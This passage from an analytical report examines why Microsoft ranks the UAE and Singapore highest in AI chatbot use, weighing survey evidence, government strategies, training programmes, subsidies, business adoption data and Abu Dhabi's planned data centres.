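Missing workers could distort surveys of AI use much more. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80% of people in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones, the reverse of the pattern in Microsoft's data. Online surveys leave out people without internet access, who can be half the population of a poor country. The researchers say the difference remains after controlling for age and education, so the people they reached in poorer countries may well be keener on AI. That fits Microsoft's finding about people with internet access, but the survey doesn't measure the rate of AI use for a whole country.

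The same problem affects richer countries. Qualtrics found that 73% of Singaporeans used AI daily, well above Microsoft's estimate of the share who used it at all. Its respondents may have counted things other than chatbots, such as recommendations in shopping apps, or they may use digital technology more than other Singaporeans do. PwC's *Confidence, trust and talent upskilling*, which reports on a survey of workers in the UAE, describes its respondents as a "young, highly-educated segment".

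### Does trust lead to use?

Edelman's October 2025 poll in five countries offers some evidence that trust comes before use. Among people who used AI less than once a month, 70% of Americans and 43% of Chinese gave distrust of the technology or worries about their data as a reason for their low use. In the United Kingdom, though, more of this group cited a lack of interest or opportunity (60%) than a lack of trust (55%). Edelman also calculated that trusting AI made a person about 16% more likely to be an enthusiastic adopter, but this category is based on how people feel about AI's growing use, not on whether they use it.

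Other results from the same poll suggest that use builds trust. In Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, people who said AI had greatly helped them understand complex ideas were 36 to 45 points more likely to trust it than people who said it had made no difference. But people who already trusted AI may have tried harder to get something out of it. Both effects probably exist, and interviewing each person only once can't separate them.

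Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), which tracks markets over time, found that ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of users in Japan in a year, and that trust rose along with use. It also found that Americans became more negative about AI even as they found more uses for it. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that worldwide trust in technology companies fell by three points going into 2026. Over the same period, Microsoft recorded rising AI use in nearly every country.

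Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. People also had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effect on society. Someone can worry about what a company does with their data and still use its chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

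## Government policy in the UAE

Microsoft argues that the UAE's government made AI familiar to residents years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2017, the UAE appointed Omar Sultan Al Olama as the world's first minister of state for AI and launched a national AI strategy. According to Microsoft, residents used AI in public services and heard about it in "national conversations" over the next five years, so chatbots seemed familiar when they arrived. Microsoft adds that the government set up regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), offered special visas to skilled workers, and relied on broad principles instead of detailed rules.

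Official documents show that most of the government's early steps on AI were for ministries, investors and technology companies, and directly involved few of the people counted in Microsoft's ranking.

### The minister and the national strategy

The 2017 strategy was mostly a plan to make government faster and cheaper. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, presented it as the next stage after the online services the country had introduced 16 years earlier and the "Smart Government" programme of 2013. The launch announcement, *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017), mentions potential savings of 50% from less paperwork and simpler transactions.

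The UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* gives a purpose for AI in each of the strategy's nine sectors. AI would reduce road accidents, help find water, make space experiments more accurate and increase the country's forests. In education it would "cut costs and enhance desire for education". None of the nine purposes involves ordinary people using AI tools themselves, but few such tools existed in 2017.

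About a year later, the government gave more detail in its *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. The first of the strategy's eight objectives is to build the country's reputation as a destination for AI talent and investment. Most of the others concern industry, research, data and regulation. A small part of the strategy aims to win over the public, mainly through free training courses for residents and a planned programme of "national AI challenges", which the government hoped would "inspire the nation to embrace AI".

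The strategy also describes public bodies already using AI to adjust transport timetables after incidents, monitor traffic with sensors, check drivers for fatigue with facial recognition, and answer customers' questions with chatbots. Passengers probably don't notice when an algorithm keeps their bus on time. The chatbots were closer to ChatGPT, but chatbots of that period mostly gave fixed answers to expected questions, and may have put people off as often as they prepared them for better ones.

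The UAE didn't start with an unusually skilled workforce, according to a government estimate that classed 40% of its workers as having good digital skills, 45% as novices and 15% as unskilled. In the United Kingdom, 56% had good digital skills. Yet Microsoft estimated that AI use in early 2025 was 23 percentage points higher in the UAE than in the UK. Both estimates could be right, because chatbots need less skill than most software. If they are, digital skills can't explain the UAE's lead over the UK.

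### Sandboxes, visas and principles

The UAE's main sandbox, RegLab, opened in January 2019. A 2018 federal law allows the Cabinet to grant temporary licences for testing new technology, including AI. The UAE Government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE* lists the resulting projects: electric cargo aircraft, self-driving vehicles, a repository of health data, and "fractional" bonds, which investors can buy in small pieces. The list includes no consumer chatbots. Other sandboxes serve financial technology, insurance and telecommunications.

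RegLab aims "to spark new markets" by speeding up the adoption of new technology, according to the Dubai Future Foundation's *UAE Regulations Lab*. UAE Legislation's *The UAE Regulations Lab Committee Discusses Various Aspects of Legislation* (2024) reports that the lab's committee was still reviewing approvals for innovative projects and young companies that year. A sandbox helps a company whose product would otherwise break a rule, such as a driverless car, but does little for a chatbot that anyone can open on a foreign website.

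Microsoft cites the UAE's "golden visa", a renewable long-term residence permit that the government introduced in 2019. Scientists, engineers and doctors can get one, but so can people who buy expensive property. In 2021 the government promised 100,000 golden visas to programmers. The UAE has about 8.8 million working-age residents (80% of 11 million). If 100,000 programmers had moved there and all used AI, they would have raised a national AI user share of 64% by only 0.4 percentage points. They would benefit the UAE mainly by building AI products and companies, which that share doesn't measure.

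Ordinary immigration rules, which long predate the AI strategy, probably matter more for the ranking than the special visas do. Most foreigners need a job to live in the UAE, so the rules bring in young workers and keep out many people who would be less likely to use AI, though they also bring in large numbers of labourers.

Microsoft doesn't say which documents its point about principles refers to. Dubai published voluntary principles for ethical AI in 2019, and the federal government issued a charter of 12 principles in 2024. The 2017 strategy had promised a law on the safe use of AI, but in 2024 the UAE still had no general AI law. Light regulation may have encouraged companies to offer AI products there. But high use doesn't require it, because Ireland, France and Spain are also on Microsoft's list of leading countries and are subject to the EU's AI Act, one of the world's most detailed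 AI laws.

### AI in schools

AI became a subject in public schools in autumn 2025. The Ministry of Education had announced the plan in May, for every year from kindergarten to grade 12, according to Aletihad's *Ministry of Education introduces AI curriculum in public schools* (2025). In October, the ministry confirmed that it had introduced the subject in all grades. Gulf News' *1,000 teachers to be deployed for UAE’s first Artificial Intelligence curriculum* reports that more than 1,000 trained teachers give the lessons, a quarter of which cover ethics. Children aged 6 to 14 have a class every two weeks, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE deploys 1,000 school teachers for AI curriculum*.

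Gulf News also reports that the curriculum should equip nearly one million students to use AI. That number is too high for the first year. Middle East AI News gives one million as the number of students starting school in the whole country, and most of them attend private schools, which the 2025 curriculum didn't cover.

The education ministry began to evaluate the effects of its AI curriculum at the end of June 2026 (Al Bayan, *«التربية» تقيّم أثر منهج الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد عامه الأول*, 2026). It surveyed parents and older pupils (Ibrahim, *«التربية» تنفذ استبيانات لقياس فاعلية «منهاج الذكاء الاصطناعي»*, 2026). For 2026–27, it merged AI with technology courses (Rasheed, *UAE approves school curriculum changes for 2026-27*, 2026).

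In September 2026 the Cabinet approved an AI curriculum for all schools, according to Paul (2026), in *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*. The government also plans to train 22,000 teachers and other educators to use AI for teaching, assessment and lesson planning, as Abigael and Grassi (2026) report in *More AI and less screen time*.

The lessons can't explain why the UAE came first, because it already led Microsoft's ranking in the first half of 2025, before they began. They could have contributed to the later rise, but only slightly, because most pupils are under 15 and so aren't part of the working-age population.

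### Public services and AI agents

Abu Dhabi, the UAE's largest emirate, wants to become the world's first "AI-native government" by 2027. In February 2026, its Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, a subsidiary of G42, to use AI in the government's internal work, starting with procurement and human resources.

Officials keep the final say in the projects announced so far for the UAE's "AI-native" government. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi and OpenAI launched a system that translates some government rules into a form software can read, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). AI then helps officials check whether an application for a permit or certificate complies, and shows which rule each assessment is based on. The first pilot, for food imports, is already in use.

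Other plans involve AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Essaid (2026) reports in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that the Department of Government Enablement plans to make agents part of its workforce and cut processing times from days to minutes. The federal government has a separate agent project, which the prime minister said would bring a "step change in government", according to Paul. Some of this work has begun, as in the pilot for food imports, but the shorter processing times and the wider use of agents are still promises.

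Even if all these projects succeed, they may have little effect on Microsoft's ranking. An importer who gets a permit sooner because an official used AI doesn't count as an AI user. A resident who asks a government chatbot how to renew a licence doesn't count either, because Microsoft looks for visits to 19 services, none of them Emirati.

OpenAI and G42 are also working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. It is likely to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and may have content restrictions. The public will keep access to the global version, with some limits on content that Emirati law prohibits. Most residents would use this global version, and the government's own AI projects contributed little to it.

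### How many people the government and Microsoft have trained

Training is the most direct way for a government to raise the number of AI users, since people who learn to use a chatbot on a course may keep using it. The UAE's first AI summer camp, in 2018, taught more than 5,000 residents the basics of AI, but it couldn't have covered ChatGPT, which came out four years later. The camp has now run for seven years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*. If it reached 5,000 new people every year, the total would be 35,000, or 0.4% of the working-age population.

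Newer programmes are much larger. Microsoft aims to train one million people in the UAE in AI by 2027, including more than 250,000 students and educators and more than 55,000 government employees, according to a company press release on Zawya. *UAE continues to top world in AI adoption with 70.1% usage rate* (Reddy, 2026) gives the same targets. Gulf News also mentions a plan to train 20,000 government employees in Abu Dhabi.

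The table compares these numbers with the UAE's 8.8 million working-age residents. The groups overlap, and some of the students are under 15.

| Programme | People | Share of working-age population | Target or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summer camp, 2018 | More than 5,000 | 0.06% | Result |
| Abu Dhabi government employees, by end of 2026 | 20,000 | 0.2% | Target |
| Teachers and other educators | 22,000 | 0.3% | Target |
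| Government employees, through Microsoft | More than 55,000 | 0.6% | Target |
| Students and educators, through Microsoft | More than 250,000 | 2.8% | Target |
| All learners, through Microsoft, by 2027 | 1 million | 11% | Target |

In the second half of 2025, the share of people using AI was 17.6 percentage points higher in the UAE than in Norway, equivalent to about 1.5 million people in the UAE. The known results of government training are far too small to explain the gap.

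Microsoft's programme could matter more for the recent growth. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, the UAE's share rose by 13.9 percentage points, or about 1.2 million people. But the press release gives only a target for 2027. It doesn't include how many people have finished a course or what counts as finishing one. Many of the students and officials who sign up presumably already use ChatGPT, and teaching them to use it better wouldn't raise the share.

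Amr Kamel, the head of Microsoft UAE, attributed the country's result to "deliberate, long-term investment". Microsoft has an interest in this explanation, and the press release that quotes him promotes the company's own $15.2 billion commitment there.

### The story about free ChatGPT Plus

In May 2025, news outlets reported that everyone in the UAE would get free access to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. No such deal came into effect that year.

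The story followed the announcement of Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", so that everyone there could use the company's products. The announcement doesn't mention ChatGPT Plus or free subscriptions, and it doesn't explain what "enable" means, although people in the UAE could already use ChatGPT.

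Some reports went further than that sentence. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, OpenAI said an "enhanced version" of ChatGPT would be free nationwide. OpenAI's written announcement does not include this, though someone at the company may have told reporters. Khaleej Times (2025), a Dubai newspaper, found that outlets reporting the offer cited no direct source and seemed to have relied on the line about enabling ChatGPT.

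The story may have had some basis. Combs (2025), in *OpenAI and UAE in talks for free ChatGPT Plus for all*, reported that OpenAI and the UAE were negotiating over free subscriptions but had no final deal. He relied on one unnamed source familiar with the country's AI strategy, and OpenAI declined to comment. A day later, Emirates 24|7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) reported that the agreement didn't include free subscriptions.

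OpenAI's later deal with Malta suggests that the talks came to nothing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced "a world's first partnership" to give ChatGPT Plus to all of a country's citizens. Maltese citizens who complete an AI course get a free one-year subscription. The partnership could hardly have been the first if the UAE had already given ChatGPT Plus to all its residents.

Free subscriptions might not have raised the UAE's AI user share much anyway. Microsoft already counts people who use the free version of ChatGPT, so a free subscription adds to the count only if it attracts someone who wasn't using AI before. Data from Malta might have shown how often that happens, but the country has too few people to be included in Microsoft's ranking.

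### Use and spending by companies

Far more companies in the UAE say they use AI than pay for it. IT Business Net's *The UAE’s AI Adoption Is a World Record* (2026) cites two sets of figures, both from companies with a commercial interest. In a survey for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, 72% of businesses said they had adopted AI in 2026, up from 53% a year earlier. The respondents were 1,000 founders and senior executives from online panels, and the UAE's AI office helped produce the survey report.

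Pemo, a Dubai company whose software manages business spending, found that 29% of businesses paid for at least one AI tool in the third quarter of 2026. The typical paying business spent 268 dirhams (about $73) a month, enough for three or four ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. Two thirds of paying businesses paid for only one tool.

These results are consistent with each other. A company can adopt AI without paying for it by letting its staff use free chatbots. Pemo's figure also understates total paid use because it leaves out AI features that come with Microsoft and Google office software. The AWS figure counts a company with one AI user the same way as a company where everybody uses AI.

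Paid use seems to be growing fast. Total spending on AI tools was about five times what it was a year earlier and made up roughly a quarter of software spending. An earlier Pemo report found that only 12% of businesses were paying for AI at the start of 2026, though the two reports may not cover the same mix of businesses.

In the third quarter, 50% of technology companies and 46% of marketing agencies paid for AI, compared with 17% of construction companies and 16% of hospitality businesses. Construction and hospitality employ many of the UAE's low-paid migrants. Their employees may use free chatbots on their own phones, but the low spending is no evidence that AI use among manual workers is close to 73.3%.

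### Did policy make people use chatbots?

The main weakness in Microsoft's argument is that the government aimed most of its early measures at public bodies and industry, while the ranking counts individuals, most of whom use foreign chatbots. A licence to test a cargo aircraft, for example, doesn't give individuals a reason to use ChatGPT.

Government policies that aren't about chatbots can still affect who uses them. The UAE has offered public services online since about 2001, and residents now handle visas, fines and official documents on their phones. People used to doing this through apps might be more willing to try a new one. The government also owns or controls many of the country's largest companies. A manager at one of these companies who has heard ministers praise AI for years would have little reason to ban ChatGPT and good reason to show that staff were using it.

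This explanation is plausible, especially the part about employers, but it depends at least as much on the UAE's online services as on its AI strategy. It also explains institutions' use of AI better than individuals'. Many foreign workers stay in the UAE for only a few years, so a large share of today's residents weren't there in 2017 and have had less time to get used to the country's AI policy.

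Microsoft cites residents' high trust in AI as evidence that government policy affected them. But under the assumptions used earlier, even if the government had created all of the UAE's extra trust, that would explain only about a third of the country's lead over the United States in AI use.

Timing is another problem. If early familiarity gave the UAE a head start, its lead should have been clearest in 2023, when chatbots were new. Microsoft's data start in late 2024, so they can't show whether it was. They do show rapid growth in the UAE in 2025 and 2026, when chatbots were no longer new anywhere. Appointing a minister in 2017 probably didn't cause that growth. Training or pressure from employers is a more likely explanation.

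A survey could test the argument by asking residents how long they have lived in the UAE. If the government's early work led to the country's high AI use, people who were there before 2022 should use AI more than newcomers of the same age, education and occupation.

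## Government policy in Singapore

Microsoft's January report has separate sections on South Korea, the UAE and DeepSeek, but mentions Singapore only in its list of early investors. Fintech News, writing about the first edition, attributed Singapore's AI use to "decades of investment in digital infrastructure and education" but named no programme. Any fuller explanation has to come from Singapore's own policies, which for most of the past decade put public services online, paid for adult education and funded research. The government did not start giving citizens access to paid chatbots until 2026.

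### Smart Nation and the two AI strategies

In November 2014, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong launched Smart Nation, a programme to use data and online services across the city. Residents know it mainly through Singpass, an older government login that the programme turned into a general digital identity. Nearly all citizens and permanent residents aged 15 and over have an account, which they use to file taxes, see medical records and sign documents. In recent years the government has spent more than S$3 billion (about US$2.3 billion) a year on information technology.

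As in the UAE, online government services may have made people more willing to try a new app. But Denmark ranked first in the United Nations' 2024 ranking of online government, ahead of Singapore, and Microsoft estimates that AI use in Denmark is less than half of Singapore's. Eurostat's survey figure for Denmark is much higher than Microsoft's, but still below 50%.

Singapore's first national AI strategy, from November 2019, set up five projects: freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease prediction, personalised education and border clearance. Like the UAE's 2017 strategy, it was mostly about institutions, though its education project did bring AI to schoolchildren.

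Singapore's second national AI strategy came out in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Its best-known target was to roughly triple the number of AI practitioners, who build and adapt AI systems, to 15,000. That is about 0.3% of Singapore's 4.5 million working-age people. The 2024 budget added more than S$1 billion over five years for computing power, talent and industry. In January 2026 the government announced another S$1 billion for AI research up to 2030, according to the Kazakh news site El.kz. Computer Weekly puts the whole national research plan for the period, which also covers fields such as quantum computing, at S$37 billion.

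These are large sums for a country of six million, but they have little to do with Microsoft's ranking. A research grant adds at most the researchers it funds to the count of AI users, and they presumably used chatbots already.

### Adult courses, schools and the civil service

SkillsFuture, the national system of training subsidies, is the policy most likely to have reached large numbers of adults. It began in 2015 with a S$500 credit for every citizen aged 25 and over. In 2024 the government gave citizens aged 40 and over another S$4,000. SkillsFuture also pays a large part of the fees for approved courses.

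About 555,000 people took training with SkillsFuture support in 2024, equal to 12% of the working-age population, although some of them were over 64. That is many times the number the UAE is known to have trained in AI, but most of the SkillsFuture courses had nothing to do with AI. Singapore's 14.5-point lead over Norway is equivalent to about 650,000 people. Even if every 2024 trainee had become a new AI user, they would have accounted for most but not all of that lead.

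SkillsFuture may have had a wider influence by making it normal for people in their forties and fifties to go back to class. Nobody has measured whether they then tried chatbots sooner than similar people elsewhere.

In public schools, the Ministry of Education has built AI into the Student Learning Space, an online platform where the AI adapts exercises to each pupil and comments on short answers. In 2025 the ministry also introduced "AI for Fun", a set of optional lessons lasting five to ten hours. Many of the pupils are too young to be counted in Microsoft's ranking, and the platform isn't on the ranking's list of services.

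Civil servants have had their own AI assistant, Pair, since 2023. Government engineers built it on commercial language models so that officials could use AI without pasting official documents into a public website. Pair isn't on Microsoft's list either, and the public service employs about 150,000 people, or 3% of the working-age population.

### Voluntary rules

Singapore has mostly given companies advice on AI instead of passing laws about it. The government published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022, and a framework for generative AI in 2024, all of them voluntary. In January 2026 it added a voluntary framework for AI agents, which advises organisations to limit in advance which systems and data an agent can reach, make particular people answerable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do.

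In the 2026 budget speech, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong also promised to review regulations and create sandboxes for AI products, according to TechNode Global (2026). In October he proposed an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents so that other countries and companies could learn from them, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

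The frameworks could matter to a bank whose lawyers want to know what a regulator will expect, but they matter much less to someone who uses ChatGPT at home. As with the UAE, light regulation explains at most a small part of Singapore's high ranking.

### The 2026 budget

The budget of 12 February 2026 focused more on the use of AI than the earlier strategies had. Wong said that Singapore's advantage was in "deploying AI effectively, responsibly, and at speed" rather than in building the largest models.

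The Ministry of Finance's *Annex C-1* sets out the measures. A new National AI Council, chaired by Wong, who is also finance minister, directs the national strategy. The six other members announced in February were the ministers responsible for trade, health, digital development, manpower, national development and transport. The council's main task is to oversee "AI Missions" in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. It can also "unlock regulations and resources", which is easier because its members include the ministers who control them. The annex gives no target for how many people should use AI.

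For companies, the main new incentive is a 400% tax deduction on up to S$50,000 of AI spending a year. It applies to the tax years 2027 and 2028, which generally cover profits made in 2026 and 2027. A company that spends the full S$50,000 can deduct S$200,000 from its taxable profit. At Singapore's corporate tax rate of 17%, that saves S$34,000. An ordinary S$50,000 business expense would save S$8,500, so the scheme is worth an extra S$25,500, or about half of what the company spent.

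Companies with small profits gain less from the deduction because Singapore exempts part of their income from tax, and a company without taxable profits gains nothing that year. The wider scheme lets businesses exchange some deductions for cash, but the ministry excluded AI spending from that option. The deduction therefore helps an established firm with an AI project more than a struggling shop, though the shop could start with a free chatbot.

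Other measures extend existing programmes. The Productivity Solutions Grant, which helps businesses buy approved software and equipment, is to cover more AI products. The TechSkills Accelerator, a training scheme for technology workers, is to teach AI skills in other professions, beginning with accountants and lawyers. Frontier Enterprise's *Key enterprise tech takeaways from Singapore Budget 2026* mentions the extension of mid-career training allowances to part-time courses, which may help more people.

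The measure closest to what Microsoft counts is six months of free access to paid AI tools for citizens who take selected AI courses.

### What had started by late 2026

Singapore's free subscriptions, unlike the rumoured offer in the UAE, are real, and they began on 16 September 2026. Tan (2026), in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses*, reports that citizens aged 18 and over qualify by attending one of more than 200 courses from about 30 training providers. They can choose from tools including ChatGPT Plus, Google AI Pro, Manus AI, Microsoft 365 Personal and a package from the telecom company Singtel with access to six AI tools.

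The programme is also open only to citizens, who make up about 60% of Singapore's population, whereas Microsoft's ranking includes permanent residents and foreign workers. Participants who choose Manus AI may not be counted in the ranking, because it wasn't on the list of services that Microsoft published in 2025.

A new Skills and Workforce Development Agency runs the scheme. The government formed it by merging SkillsFuture Singapore with the state employment service (Oh, 2026, *New skills agency opens one-stop career hub*). On the same day, the agency opened a careers centre and a website for employers, and released a 12-question online quiz that recommends courses. The Ministry of Manpower (2026) had promised a self-test of this kind in April. Smaller firms are to get money towards redesigning jobs, and advice from larger companies that have already done so.

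Support for small firms also grew outside the budget. The ride-hailing company Grab is working with the government to help 10,000 restaurants, shops and online sellers use AI, partly through a two-day course, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands SME AI and cybersecurity support under Digital Enterprise Blueprint*. In October the government announced more such partnerships with technology firms, as Chakraborty reported in *IMDA expands digital support for SMEs* (2026).

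Companies claim the tax deduction for 2026 spending on returns they file in 2027, so its cost and take-up will be unknown until then. There is also no figure yet for how many people have received a free subscription.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The official figures come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that regulates and promotes the digital economy. Singapore defines small and medium-sized firms as those with annual sales of up to S$100 million or no more than 200 employees. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are from IMDA's 2025 report, and those for 2025 are from its October 2026 report, as quoted in Tao's *Singapore digital economy grows to 19.3 per cent of GDP* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Singapore's digital economy grows by $7.6b in 2025* (2026).

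| Share using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized firms | 4.2% | 14.5% | 23.4% |
| Large firms | 44.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| All firms | – | 14.7% | 23.5% |

The share of small firms using AI rose more than fivefold in two years. IMDA attributes the jump in 2024 mainly to ready-made generative AI tools. In 2025, nearly 90% of the firms that used AI had bought or downloaded off-the-shelf tools, but only 28.3% adapted such tools to their own needs. Two in five were expanding their use of AI or already used it across the whole organisation. Another 12.1% of organisations planned to start using AI within a year, up from 5.6% in 2023.

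The figure for all firms is almost the same as the one for small firms because nearly all firms are small. It gives a family restaurant the same weight as a bank with 10,000 employees, so it is a poor measure of how many people use AI at work.

IMDA's survey of workers found a much higher rate of AI use. In 2026, 85.7% said they used AI tools at work, up from 78% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026). Tech Edition gives the 2025 figure as 73.8%, which would make the rise almost 12 points. The lower figure may come from an earlier survey, or IMDA may have revised it.

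The share of workers who use AI (86%) is higher than the share of firms that do (23%), partly because large firms, most of which use AI, each employ far more people. Many employees of the other firms probably use ChatGPT on their own, even though their company has not adopted AI. The survey may also have included too many office workers.

The survey's 86% is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's estimate if the survey covers everyone with a job. AsiaOne's figures for technology jobs imply total employment of about 4.1 million, and 86% of those workers would equal 78% of the working-age population. Microsoft's figure for the same spring was 64.3%. The two figures are more compatible if the survey covers only the roughly 2.4 million citizens and permanent residents in work. About 2.1 million of them would then use AI, and about 40% of the remaining working-age people would have to use it to reach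 Microsoft's total. That share is plausible because the remaining people are mostly foreign workers, students and people without jobs.

No official survey gives the share of all residents who use AI. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government had studied use by individuals, and the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), referred him to IMDA's data on companies and workers. *Shaping Singapore's AI Era*, a survey by the consultancy Public First, comes closer to measuring use by all residents. It classed 29% of people as non-users, 46% as light users, 21% as intermediate users and 4% as "super users". In total, 71% were users, somewhat above Microsoft's estimate, and nearly two thirds of them were light users.

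### Workers and their managers

Of the workers who told IMDA about the benefits of AI, 72.9% mentioned productivity, 68.9% the quality of their work and 68.2% their ability to solve problems. These are their own impressions. In Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, a survey about AI at work, 66% of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, compared with 58% worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026).

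Singapore has one of the highest rates of AI use in the world, but its managers seem no more united about it than managers elsewhere. Only 24% of Singapore's AI users said their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy, compared with a world average of 26%. The two-point difference means little, because chance alone could move the result by more than that if Microsoft asked 1,000 people in Singapore.

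This counts against the idea that Singaporeans use AI because their employers planned it well. It isn't conclusive, because leaders who disagree about strategy can still all encourage people to use a chatbot. The survey also covers only AI users, so it can't show whether confused leadership keeps other workers from starting. Microsoft's emphasis on the problem is a reason for caution, because the company sells software and advice that a company with an unclear strategy might want.

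Sopri (2026), in *Adoption is not capability*, describes a related weakness in small companies, where a firm's whole ability to use AI often depends on one person. If that person leaves, the firm may stop using it. Sopri cites a study for Amazon's cloud business in which three quarters of small financial firms said they used AI, far above IMDA's average for small firms in all industries. Wong similarly said in the budget speech that many firms claim to use AI but few find it easy to rebuild their systems and jobs around it.

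### Why growth was slower than in the UAE

Microsoft's estimate of AI use rose by 9.3 percentage points in the UAE and 3.4 in Singapore between the second half of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Jassem wrote in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) that the UAE is "pulling further ahead".

Saturation does not easily explain why growth in AI use slowed more in Singapore than in the UAE. Use was already higher in the UAE, so a limit common to both countries should have slowed growth there at least as much.

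Singapore could still be close to a limit on AI use that is lower than the UAE's. If the UAE's limit is 100%, its rise from 64.0% to 73.3% means that 26% of the remaining non-users started using AI. Singapore's rise from 60.9% to 64.3% would represent the same progress toward its limit if that limit were about 74%. If the UAE's limit is 90%, Singapore's would have to be about 70%.

A lower limit in Singapore is plausible because it has many more people in their fifties and early sixties, and older people use AI less. Public First's 71% also falls within that range, though it is an estimate of current use, and some of the other 29% may start later. IMDA found that the share of workers using AI at work rose by nearly 8 points in a year, but this does not rule out saturation in Microsoft's measure, because someone who already used ChatGPT at home and then began using it at work adds to IMDA's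 count but not to Microsoft's.

Microsoft's method could also have exaggerated the difference. In the earlier illustration for the UAE, a rise in the mobile ratio from 1 to 1.39 would lift the estimate from 64.0% to 73.3%, which would account for the country's whole gain even if AI use on computers hadn't changed. StatCounter publishes the traffic data, so outsiders could check whether the ratio rose in the UAE and stayed flat in Singapore, but they couldn't check how Microsoft used the data.

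Population growth is another possible source of error. If people moving to the UAE with their laptops raised its population by 5% and Microsoft kept using an old population figure, the country would appear to have more computers per person than it does. In the same illustration, that would raise the estimate from 64.0% to 66.4%. Singapore's population grows more slowly, so the error there would be smaller.

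The free subscriptions can't have affected these figures, because they began in September and Microsoft's latest data end in June. The tax deduction could have encouraged some companies to buy AI earlier in the year, but it gives individuals no reason to start using a chatbot. If policy explains the difference, it is more likely because the UAE did more in early 2026 than because Singapore did less than before. Microsoft's training programme in the UAE is the most likely policy explanation, though its results are unknown.

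The subscriptions should have little effect on later editions of the ranking. One percentage point in Singapore is about 45,000 people. If 86% of the participants already use AI, like the workers in IMDA's survey, about 320,000 people would have to take a course to add that many new users.

The available evidence therefore rules out both a limit common to the two countries and any influence of the free subscriptions on growth up to June. It can't distinguish a lower limit in Singapore from a flaw in Microsoft's method or the effect of training in the UAE. An annual survey could distinguish them if it used the same questions in both countries and included one about why new users had started.

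## Data centres in the UAE

Microsoft lists early investment in digital infrastructure first among its reasons for high AI use in the UAE and five other countries. The UAE's biggest project of this kind is a planned campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest outside the United States. The first computers on the campus were due to start running in late 2026. Microsoft's latest usage data end in June, so those computers can't have helped put the country first.

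### Power, cooling, cables and chips

An AI data centre houses thousands of specialised chips that train AI models or run them for users. Companies usually describe its size by the electrical power it can supply, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). A cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip including the cabinet's other equipment.

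The UAE generates most of its electricity from gas. Four nuclear reactors at Barakah, in Abu Dhabi, supply about a quarter, and solar parks supply most of the rest. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. Running 5 GW all year takes about 44 terawatt-hours, so if that is a quarter, national demand is around 175 terawatt-hours. The first gigawatt would add about 5% to demand, which is manageable, but the whole campus would need several large new power stations.

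Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Summer temperatures in Abu Dhabi pass 45°C, so operators can't rely on outside air for cooling and have to pipe chilled liquid past the chips. Cooling by evaporating water would use less electricity, but the UAE gets most of its drinking water by desalination, which uses a lot of energy.

Engineers measure the overhead by dividing a site's total power by the power that reaches its computers. If the result is 1.3, a site that draws 200 MW has about 154 MW for computing. It is often unclear whether an announced capacity figure includes cooling, so two "200 MW" projects may differ by a quarter or more in the power available for computing.

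Data centres also need fast links between their chips and to the outside world. The UAE's main connections to Europe and Asia are undersea cables, several of which pass through the Red Sea. Damage to cables there in September 2025 slowed internet traffic in the UAE and delayed some of Microsoft's cloud services. Distance matters less for chatbots than for video calls, since an extra tenth of a second is hardly noticeable in an answer that takes several seconds.

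The UAE can provide land, power and cooling itself, but it makes no advanced AI chips. It buys them from American companies, mainly Nvidia, and needs the US government's permission to import them.

### Capacity in use and under construction

Industry estimates from 2025 put the total capacity of the UAE's working data centres between 250 and 500 MW, depending on what they include. Khazna, a subsidiary of G42, has claimed more than 70% of the market. The table shows the main additions.

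| Project | Capacity | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | 800 MW | To follow the first phase |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4,000 MW | Under redesign |
| Microsoft and G42's expansion, built by Khazna | 200 MW | First part due by the end of 2026 |
| Khazna's AI site in Ajman | 100 MW | In development |

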